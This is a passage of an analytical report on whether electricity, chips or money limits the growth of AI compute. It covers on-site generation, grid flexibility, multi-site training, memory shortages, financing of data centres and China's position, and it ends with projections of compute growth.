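The IEA found that on-site plants need 30–70% more generating capacity than the demand they serve. Most of the extra capacity is spares. A 300 MW site could run on six 50 MW turbines, but it needs eight, or 33% more, to keep running with one under repair and another broken. With 100 MW turbines, it needs five instead of three, or 67% more.

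Smaller machines need less spare capacity but more upkeep. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, a total of at least 2.1 GW for 1.4 GW of IT capacity. If each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, staff will do about 2,200 services a year, or six a day.

Pandey and colleagues gave these costs and lead times in December 2025, when both were rising:

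| Generator | Size of each unit | Cost per kW | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine adapted from a jet engine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |

A site with 1 GW of IT capacity, 30% overhead and 50% spare equipment needs 1.95 GW of generators, which would cost $2.9–3.9 billion at these prices. Batteries and price rises since then probably explain most of the difference from the later estimate of $5 billion. By either estimate, the plant adds 8–13% to the $38 billion cost of the site.

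An isolated plant also has to handle sudden changes in demand on its own, while on a large grid the spinning mass of hundreds of generators absorbs them. At the first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second during training, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth it.

Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of IT capacity in American data centres by the end of 2026. They count binding orders for another 75 GW of equipment, including about 20 GW ordered in a single quarter. The IEA expects only 15–27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030. If plants have 50% spare capacity, 75 GW of equipment could meet about 50 GW of demand, so spares explain only part of the gap between the orders and the IEA's forecast.

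Analysts disagree about how many of the planned projects will succeed. The IEA's satellite tracking showed that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned sites, and Jenkins doubts that many of the projects will work out as intended. On-site gas has worked at a scale of a few gigawatts, but a developer with a binding order for engines may still lack a pipeline or a permit. The developer of one planned Texas campus has applied to run 5,230 MW of generators but has a gas contract large enough for about 750 MW.

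### Solar power and batteries

A solar farm needs no gas pipeline and emits nothing that requires an air permit. But it averages only 15–25% of its peak output, so a steady gigawatt requires 4–7 GW of panels. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that sun-tracking panels would take up 20,000 acres and need 30,000 workers to install. Fixed panels might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers, though each produces less power.

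The batteries have to last through the night and bad weather. A 14-hour winter night at 1 GW takes 14 GWh of storage, or $1.4 billion if batteries cost $100 per kWh before installation. Three days at half the normal solar output would take another 36 GWh, or $3.6 billion. A developer spending $38 billion on a site could afford this, but a gas generator or a grid connection covers rare bad weeks more cheaply.

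The best working example is a small data centre in Sparks, Nevada. The developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run it since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, or about 41 hours without service. The American grid averages about 99.93%, or six hours of outages a year.

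A solar site without a grid connection also has a safety problem. Circuit breakers trip when a short circuit causes a surge of current. Turbines and engines supply five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, but the electronics on batteries and solar panels limit their current to 1.2–2 times normal, which may be too little to trip a breaker. Developers can install large spinning machines to provide the surge, at extra cost.

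### Nuclear plants and sites abroad

Microsoft agreed in 2024 to spend $16 billion on power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to Mother Jones (2025). NextEra, an electricity company, plans a similar restart for Google. Amazon and Google have also invested in companies designing small modular reactors, which factories would build in standard sections.

Nuclear power runs day and night and needs little fuel, but it offers little to developers who need power soon. The United States has few closed reactors that could be restarted, and the new designs are untested. A typical American reactor produces about 1 GW, so two restarts would supply less than Microsoft's Fairwater campus should need in 2028. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues expected nuclear power to add hardly any supply for data centres for about three years.

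A quicker option is to build beside an existing power plant. In December 2025, federal regulators ordered the grid operator PJM to make this easier, which could let developers avoid waiting for new transmission lines, Latitude Media reported. In Texas, regulators have approved a 760 MW data centre next to a 1,099 MW gas plant.

When an existing plant supplies a new customer, it has less power for its old ones. Under the Texas approval, the grid operator can therefore order the data centre to reduce its use or switch to backup power, and order the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

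Building abroad avoids American grid queues, but other countries often have their own, including Britain and Germany. Before the war, the Gulf states had planned 8–10 GW of data centres. That is less than half of the 21 GW that *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) projects American data centres will add in 2026 alone. China has far more room to grow because it generates over twice as much electricity as America and is adding to its supply much faster, but American export controls restrict its access to chips.

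### Using less power at the peak

A data centre could get a connection sooner by agreeing to draw less from the grid when demand is highest. In the best-known estimate, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University (2025) found that the existing American grid could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their yearly use by 0.25%.

The method compares hourly demand with the highest peak that each regional grid has already met. Suppose a grid has met a peak of 100 GW, and developers add data centres that draw a constant 5 GW. The data centres must cut back whenever everyone else uses more than 95 GW. If they cut an average of 2.5 GW for 44 hours a year, they lose 110 GWh, or 0.25% of the 43,800 GWh they would otherwise use.

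The estimate assumes that the new demand is constant and that data centres always cut back on request. It also treats each region as a whole, without checking whether a particular line or substation could carry the power. Many sites would still need local upgrades, so Varun Sivaram of the Council on Foreign Relations went too far when he told Mother Jones that the study proved America could have 100 GW more data centres "by doing absolutely nothing". He was launching a company in this field at the time.

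A 0.25% cut over a year is equivalent to a complete shutdown for 22 hours or a 25% reduction for 88 hours. The industry's most common standard allows only 1.6 hours of downtime a year, and the strictest allows 26 minutes, according to Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*. But AI companies have relaxed their requirements. Many of Meta's AI data centres aim for 99% uptime, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. At $11 billion of revenue per gigawatt, losing 0.25% costs about $28 million a year, far less than a year's delay would cost.

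A common objection is that the 22 hours of interruption may fall close together. The longest interruption determines how much battery capacity a site needs to keep running. At $100 per kWh, a 1 GW site would need $200 million of batteries for two-hour interruptions, but 22 GWh, or $2.2 billion, if all 22 hours fell in one stretch. The Duke study found that interruptions would last 1.7 hours on average, but a heatwave can bring several on consecutive days with little time to recharge.

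Jenkins's group at Princeton, with the modelling firm encoord and the software company Camus, tested this by modelling a 500 MW data centre at each of six locations on a real utility's transmission network. Two locations needed almost no cuts in grid power. The other four needed 7, 11, 13 and 35 hours of cuts a year, and the longest interruption was five hours at three of them and 16 hours at the fourth. Batteries would cost roughly $250 million to cover five hours and $800 million to cover 16, compared with about $19 billion to build and equip the site.

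The Princeton study includes power lines, whose omission is the main weakness of the Duke estimate. But it covers only one utility, and Camus sells software for flexible connections. The contracts the study envisages would also let the utility cut supply up to 20% of the time, so a lender would have to trust the forecast that actual cuts will stay below 1%.

Real trials have been small. S&P Global describes one in which a cluster of 256 chips cut its power by 25% for three hours without interrupting critical work. At 1.75 kW per chip, the cluster drew about 450 kW, and a 1 GW data centre is more than 2,000 times larger. The trial shows that software can slow some jobs while protecting others, but not that a grid operator can rely on such power cuts across a region.

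Switching to on-site generators already works at a larger scale. xAI's first Memphis site takes power from the grid most of the time and runs its own generators when demand peaks, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

Utilities have been slow to offer flexible connections. Camus's chief executive, Astrid Atkinson, told Roberts in March 2026 that, in practice, data centres were still being built only with connections for their full demand. Texas was writing rules to change this.

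Ontiveros and colleagues expect yearly additions of American data centres to grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. If they grow at a steady rate, developers would use up even the full 76 GW during 2028. Dwarkesh Podcast gives the same date for its more optimistic AI scenarios.

### One training run across many sites

Spare power often comes in amounts of a few hundred megawatts, too little for the largest training runs expected by 2030. Epoch AI therefore designed a 10 GW run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas plant with 300–800 MW of unused capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would link them. Training would repeat four steps:

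1. Every site holds a copy of the model, and its chips process a share of a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. This takes about 4.8 seconds.
2. The chips calculate the gradient, the set of small changes to the model's parameters that would improve its answers on that share.
3. The sites send their gradients around the network and combine them.
4. Every site makes the same combined change to its copy and begins the next batch.

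The third step is to calculate how much time distance adds. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, so at 16 bits each, a gradient contains about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link that carries 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second needs 0.19 seconds to send it, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre. Together, these delays equal about 4.5% of the time for a batch, so a 100-day run takes less than 105 days even if no communication overlaps with calculation.

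Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 0.2% of the cost of the data centres and servers, which would be about $240 billion.

Companies have tried this on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. The imagined model is over 200 times larger than NVIDIA's and would run at 23 sites. The calculation shows that this is physically possible and within budget, but the engineering could still be difficult. More links mean more failures, and each state along the route has its own permits.

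The power supply is a bigger weakness of the design than the communication between sites. The largest plant on Epoch AI's list, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs mainly when demand peaks. A data centre that used the plant's 800 MW all year would leave the grid without that capacity on the hottest days. The design works only if the sites reduce their demand at the peak or someone builds more plants. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can first, and to link distant ones when they run out of better options.

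Training over the public internet, on computers owned by many different people, is much harder. Epoch AI finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year but is unlikely to match the leading companies' computing power this decade.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid entirely by putting data centres in space. In a suitable orbit, solar panels get sunlight almost all the time, so a data centre there would need few batteries.

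Launch is the main cost of computing in orbit. If a complete satellite weighs 20 kg for each kilowatt of computing, a gigawatt would require 20,000 tonnes of satellites. At about $1,500 per kg, roughly the list price for a fully loaded Falcon Heavy rocket, launching them would cost $30 billion. To match the $5 billion cost of an on-site gas plant, the launch price would have to fall to $250 per kg. This comparison excludes the satellites' panels and radiators and the gas plant's fuel.

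Cooling is possible but takes a lot of space. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can only radiate it, at a rate that depends on temperature:

**heat radiated per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴**

Here ε is how well the surface radiates (about 0.9 for a good radiator), σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, or 27°C, a panel radiates about 410 watts per square metre from each side. Radiating a gigawatt of heat takes at least 1.2 square kilometres of two-sided panels, and more if the panels also absorb sunlight. Hotter radiators can be smaller, but the chips also run hotter.

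Tests of orbital data centres are at a very early stage. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip, and Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Technicians cannot replace a failed chip in orbit. Unless launch becomes several times cheaper, orbital data centres will not relieve a power shortage this decade.

### When the turbines are sold out

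The economic argument shows that developers can afford expensive power, but they also need equipment to generate it, and gas turbine makers have no free delivery slots until after 2030. Contrary to Epoch AI, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity supply the tightest constraint on American computing.

A developer with enough money can get a turbine sooner by buying another buyer's place in the queue. In one resale, the new owner paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more after all the extra costs. The resale gets one developer its power sooner but doesn't increase the world's supply of turbines. If the seller is a utility, the grid loses a power plant that other data centres were waiting for.

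Higher payments for turbines would help the industry as a whole only if they funded new factories. Dwarkesh Podcast calculates that the three largest turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from roughly 100 GW of turbines, and that they invest about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If AI companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. The makers are cautious because they expanded in the early 2000s and nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed. Buyers could overcome this caution by paying in advance, but the factories would still take years to build. The turbine blades also need rare metals, including yttrium, which China controls.

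Developers have had more success switching to other machines. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for on-site power in late 2025 and 22 by September 2026. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and the engine maker INNIO plans to raise output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030. Utilities buy few of these engines, so most of this expansion adds supply rather than taking power from the grid.

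Skilled workers may be harder to add than engines. SemiAnalysis forecasts that American data-centre construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. The most efficient gas plants need boilermakers for their high-pressure steam systems, and the country has only 10,200 of them. Engines don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians, and so does the data centre next door. Building more of the equipment in factories could reduce the work on site by about 63%.

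Developers have therefore been able to spend money to shorten the wait for power, but not to eliminate it. At late-2025 lead times, a developer could have engines in 15–24 months, while a data centre takes 12–18 months to build. A developer who ordered both on the same day would wait at most about a year longer for power than for the building, provided that the permits and the gas arrived on time.

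## Whether power, chips or money limits the growth of compute

A developer that gets power a year sooner gains computing capacity only if it also has chips to install and money to pay for them. Nobody publishes industry-wide totals for all three, so analysts look for signs of which is scarcest. Chips sitting in a warehouse point to a shortage of powered buildings, and empty racks in a powered building point to a shortage of chips. If a company cancels a project when it could get both chips and a powered building, it has probably run short of money. Since late 2025, people in the industry have variously named power, chips and money as the main bottleneck, and most of them stood to gain from the claim they made.

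### Chips without buildings

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* quotes him as saying he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings close to a power supply and ready for servers. At that point Microsoft could have increased its computing capacity with another powered building but not with more chips, so powered buildings were the binding constraint.

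Nadella was denying that there was a glut of computing, and a shortage of buildings is a more reassuring explanation for idle chips than a shortage of customers. But his statement is more credible than most because he also admitted that Microsoft had bought hardware before it could use it. Sam Altman was on the same podcast, and his company, OpenAI, was urging the US government to expand electricity generation, which would benefit OpenAI. A warm shell (a building ready for chips to be installed) requires builders, electricians and transformers as well as power, so Nadella was partly describing a construction problem.

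Microsoft was still waiting for computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Its capital spending that quarter, including finance leases, was $45.2 billion, against its own forecast of $50 billion. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese news site, attributes the shortfall to late delivery of capacity that Microsoft had agreed to rent from other companies. Those companies could have been short of power, chips or finished halls. Microsoft expects some of the late capacity in the first half of 2027. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the $4.8 billion shortfall would pay for only about 0.13 GW.

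About 75% of Microsoft's capital spending that quarter went on chips and other short-lived equipment, up from 50% a year earlier. This suggests the company now has more buildings ready to fill, although higher memory prices would also raise that share.

### Memory and the price of chips

The strongest evidence for a chip shortage is the lack of high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA expects to last through at least 2027. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* reported that makers of this memory had already sold nearly all their output until 2026, and that much of the growth in supply came from converting production lines for ordinary memory. Packaging was the other bottleneck, and TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024. Processor wafers were plentiful by comparison, since that year's H100s needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant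 process.

The 30% rise in chip rents in early 2026 is weaker evidence of a chip shortage, because rent also covers the building and electricity and rises when any of the three is scarce. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is competition for capacity between Anthropic and OpenAI. The price of uninstalled parts is a better guide to what is scarce. Microsoft expects higher memory costs to add to its spending in early 2027, and companies would have little reason to pay more for memory if buildings were the only shortage.

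Chip makers benefit from talk of a shortage, because it encourages customers to order early and accept higher prices. TSMC's planned spending suggests that its view is sincere, though. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that the company planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that customers were still asking for more. The IEA, an intergovernmental agency, doesn't profit from chip sales. But unfilled orders exaggerate the shortage, since some are for buildings that don't exist yet.

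The evidence suggests that chips, especially memory, are the binding constraint for the industry in 2026. Nvidia could meet only about 70% of demand in August, even though its data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year. Customers probably wouldn't have kept buying so many chips if they had nowhere to put most of them. Power can still be the constraint at individual companies and sites, as it was at Microsoft in 2025.

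### Spending close to $1 trillion a year

*Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), from the Italian news site LaC News24, puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta, or about $745 billion in total. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that spending by these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to cover the difference.

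The Information, a technology news site, described capital as the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies need large sums to buy the chips they rent out, so they know the problem well. But they also want investors to see an opportunity. A small cloud company's trouble raising money does little to limit the world's total compute if Microsoft or Amazon buys the chips instead.

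Investors have become less patient with the large companies too. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 10% in after-hours trading in October after it burned through $9.07 billion of cash in a quarter, according to The Standard's *Cash is king as investors draw new battle lines* (2026). Alphabet still expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. Oracle is closer to a limit because it plans to cap outside financing, and its shares rose almost 11% on the day it announced its plans.

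Bank of America estimates that the largest companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in. Five of them sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, so the bond market has already supplied enough to cover a gap of that size.

Anthropic is a harder test, because it had less than $9 billion of yearly revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips:

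1. Anthropic agrees to lease the equipment for five years.
2. A company set up for this one deal borrows from investors, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying and a sale of the equipment does not cover the debt, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, makes up losses on $30 billion of it.

Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports. They wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not support, which is also repaid last. Paying the higher rate on the $24 billion that carries 5.75% would cost Anthropic another $660 million a year. That is less than 2% of its spending on compute, which was running at close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

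The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the company renting the buildings for Anthropic stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2026, but the suppliers' promises may be hard to repeat on a larger scale. Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on a little over 1 GW, and its partners in the deal hope to finance more than 20 GW by 2028. On the same terms, Broadcom could owe as much as $580 billion on 20 GW. A fall in demand for AI could make several developers default at once, and suppliers would then have to cover many losses at the same time.

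### China's plentiful electricity

Power does not appear to be the main limit on compute everywhere. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* reports that Chinese industrial electricity bills are 30% lower on average. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

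Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives enough detail to separate the causes:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| Power for each | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW | 2.5 times |

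With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, Horinger could have about 200,000 H100-equivalents on the same power. The rest of the gap comes from the size of the site. Horinger was also expensive at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly twice the figure of about $42,000 for an American site.

Lack of power does not seem to be keeping the site small. Epoch AI assumes that only 76% of the rack space in Huawei's buildings is in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. A shortage of chips could explain the empty racks, although data centres everywhere fill up gradually.

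DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is planning a site of about 1 GW elsewhere in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can make. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each chip equals about half an H100 and needs about 1.8 kW of IT power. At that rate, 160,000 chips would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents and use less than a third of the planned gigawatt.

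Huawei's main constraint is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its output will be around 99 times Huawei's (11 × 9). Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

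American export controls are the main reason this comparison is hard to interpret. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that nobody can legally sell Nvidia's best chips in China. Epoch AI finds that the controls also block Huawei's most important ways of increasing production. China's chip shortage is therefore largely the result of policy, including China's own. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Beijing has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

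*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if the United States relaxed its export controls, three million Nvidia H200 chips sold to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. At 1.75 kW each, the chips would need a little over 5 GW, which China could probably supply. By this estimate, chips, not power, limit the growth of compute there. The article argues for keeping the controls, so it may emphasize how much the chips would help, but Epoch AI's memory figures also suggest that chips are the constraint.

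Money and software may also hold China back. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimates that American companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese ones. That alone would leave a large gap in compute even if both countries could buy the same chips, though Chinese companies might invest more if they could get better chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

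China's experience shows that plentiful power does not produce much AI compute without good chips. This is weak evidence about the United States, where companies can buy any chip they can find. The LessWrong reader thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters EUV lithography while American developers run short of power.

### The growth of total compute

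New computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the roughly sixfold growth that Epoch AI reports for 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth in the installed total has also slowed, from threefold in 2025 to 2.6-fold in the latest year. This second slowdown follows from the first, so it need not mean that a new bottleneck has appeared.

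Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including about 13.3 million that year, when the total tripled. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, companies will add 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million, or 2.7 times the 2025 total. In 2027 they will add 83 million, bringing the total to 137 million, or 2.6 times the 2026 total. The total's annual growth keeps falling towards 2.5-fold even though additions grow at the same rate each year.

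Most of this growth comes from spending. The largest companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these would increase compute 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), a little below the observed rate. If memory stays scarce, more of the extra spending will go on higher prices and less on additional chips.

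### Epoch AI's 2024 ceilings

Epoch AI's 2024 study asked whether the compute used for the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would require a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 5,000 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The study estimated separately how large a run each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (operations) | Multiple of the run needed |
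|---|---|---|
| Power, with linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1–10 |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5–25 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3–1,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 15–500 |

Epoch AI expected power to limit the growth of compute first, and chips second. Training Llama 3.1 took 27 MW. For a run 5,000 times larger, Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, a simpler number format to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 GW.

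To find out whether one company could get 6 GW for a single training run, Epoch AI projected 30 GW of American AI capacity in 2030. It assumed that the largest company would have a third of this and use 80% of its share for the run, which comes to about 8 GW. The 30 GW projection now looks far too low, since the United States probably had 15 GW or more at the end of 2025. The 80% assumption looks too high, because Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* later found that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If the country has 50–100 GW in 2030, and the largest company has a third of it and can spare a third of that share for one run, the run gets 6–11 GW, so the original conclusion still holds.

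The outlook for chips has improved more. A training run that keeps up with the trend needs about 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company holds a fifth of the world's supply, the world needs 100 million in total, and at recent growth rates it will pass that number during 2027.

The amount of usable data limits how large training runs can grow. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, roughly 30 times the largest known training set. Under the standard scaling rule, developers enlarge the model in step with the data, so 30 times the data supports about 900 times the compute. That allows a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of what the trend requires. Images, video and AI-written text would have to supply the rest. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still judged that data, hardware and energy could sustain the trend, but the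 quality of these other sources of data is hard to predict.

Latency, the time signals take to travel between chips, limits how many batches of training data a run can process, and using very large batches to compensate wastes computation. Across an 11,000 km loop of fibre, each batch would need at least 0.11 seconds for communication. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million batches, enough for a run about 300 times larger than the trend requires. Of the four limits, this one is the furthest from being reached.

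Epoch AI's view of power has since changed. In April 2025 it projected that the leading AI system of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW, and that power was the most likely of the three to run short, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By September it listed investor sentiment and regulation, along with chips and energy, as credible causes of a slowdown, and in December it argued that most people overrate the power problem.

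### Three scenarios from CSIS

CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, published soon after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, examines the same question for the United States alone. It models three scenarios for how long rapid growth in AI investment lasts. In the "Dot-Com Boom", the growth lasts two years and ends around 2025. In the "PC Explosion", it lasts until 2028, and in the "Second Industrial Revolution", it continues for eight years or more.

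The two-year scenario has already proved wrong, because the largest companies expected to spend about 75% more in 2026 than in 2025. The longest scenario reaches $2.35 trillion of total spending and 84 GW of power by 2030. That spending total now looks low, because the big technology companies' capital spending for 2025 and 2026 comes to nearly half of it, about $1.1 trillion, though this includes projects abroad and some unrelated to AI. The 84 GW is within the range of current forecasts, and reaching it would require American AI capacity to grow 30–41% a year from 15–22.5 GW at the end of 2025.

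CSIS judges that finance and chips are manageable and that power is the hardest problem. It calculates that AI would need 15–50% of TSMC's capacity in 2030, assuming no war interrupts supply from Taiwan. But this calculation covers processors and omits memory, which is now the scarcest part. Its model also treats better algorithms as a fall in the price of chips, so it probably overstates how many chips a given sum will buy.

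Interest and depreciation on AI equipment would rise from $30 billion in 2024 to $430 billion in 2030. American businesses together should by then be paying $7.3 trillion a year in interest and depreciation, so the economy could bear the cost. CSIS adds that AI could pay for itself by making software engineers 42% more productive, since their wages will exceed $1 trillion. This is true if companies want 42% more software, but to save $430 billion in wages on the same amount of software, they would have to employ 43% fewer engineers, and those who remained would need to be about 75% more productive.

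### Demand for AI output and the capacity to supply it

Token use is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold. Actual use can't exceed supply, because chips must produce a token before anyone can use it. Companies could make up the difference between the two rates by using smaller models and better software, or by moving chips from other work.

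To estimate supply, Epoch AI calculated how fast Kimi K2.6 could run on the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute. It then corrected the result using 111 real test runs. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000, as a long coding session might.

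All providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them input. With eight input tokens for each output token, that is about 560 million output tokens a second. If a third of the chips serve users, they can produce 12 times as many. Demand grows by a factor of 10 each year and supply by a factor of 3.4, so demand gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 each year and would catch up in a little over two years. If every request were as long as the coding session, demand would catch up in about 16 months.

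A shortage could come sooner, because the leading companies' models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. Software engineers alone could also cause one. If all the engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. Anthropic has already reduced its users' quotas at busy times. Epoch AI expects the price of using the largest models to rise, and everyday users to move to smaller models that keep improving.

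### How leading developers outgrow the total

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that they had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its example, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Setting the total at 100 to begin with gives:

| Year | World | Two leaders | Everyone else | Leaders' share |
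|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |

In the sixth year, the two leaders would need more compute than the world had. If the world's total grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, they would reach that point in the fourth year. In practice they would run short earlier, because Google and Meta will not rent out all their chips, which they also need for search, advertising and their own models.

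A developer can get more compute by renting existing capacity, which doesn't increase the world's total. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Once the leaders have taken over most of the compute that others will give up, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's total. To keep quadrupling, they would need the industry to quadruple its additions every year. In 2025 the industry added 2.7 times as much compute as in 2024 for about 70% more money, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much. If that continued, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year. If chips improved by only the usual 30% a year, spending would have to grow 3.1-fold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would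 reach between $6 trillion and $10 trillion in 2029, or about 6–9% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Without such a change, money would come to limit the leaders even if power and chips were available. Their compute would still grow, because they could keep buying chips on a constant budget. If the world had 137 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and spending then stayed flat, a 30% yearly improvement in chips would raise the total by about 80% in 2028 and a further 57% in 2029, before subtracting chips that wear out.

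## What slower growth in compute would do to AI progress

Slower growth in compute would not necessarily slow AI progress by the same amount, because better algorithms can make up part of the difference. Developers can also improve the performance of finished models by letting them reason for longer or giving them better software to work with.

### From compute to ability

Analysts often combine training compute and algorithms in one quantity:

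**effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency**

If a developer uses four times as much compute and better algorithms make each calculation worth three times as much, effective compute rises 12-fold.

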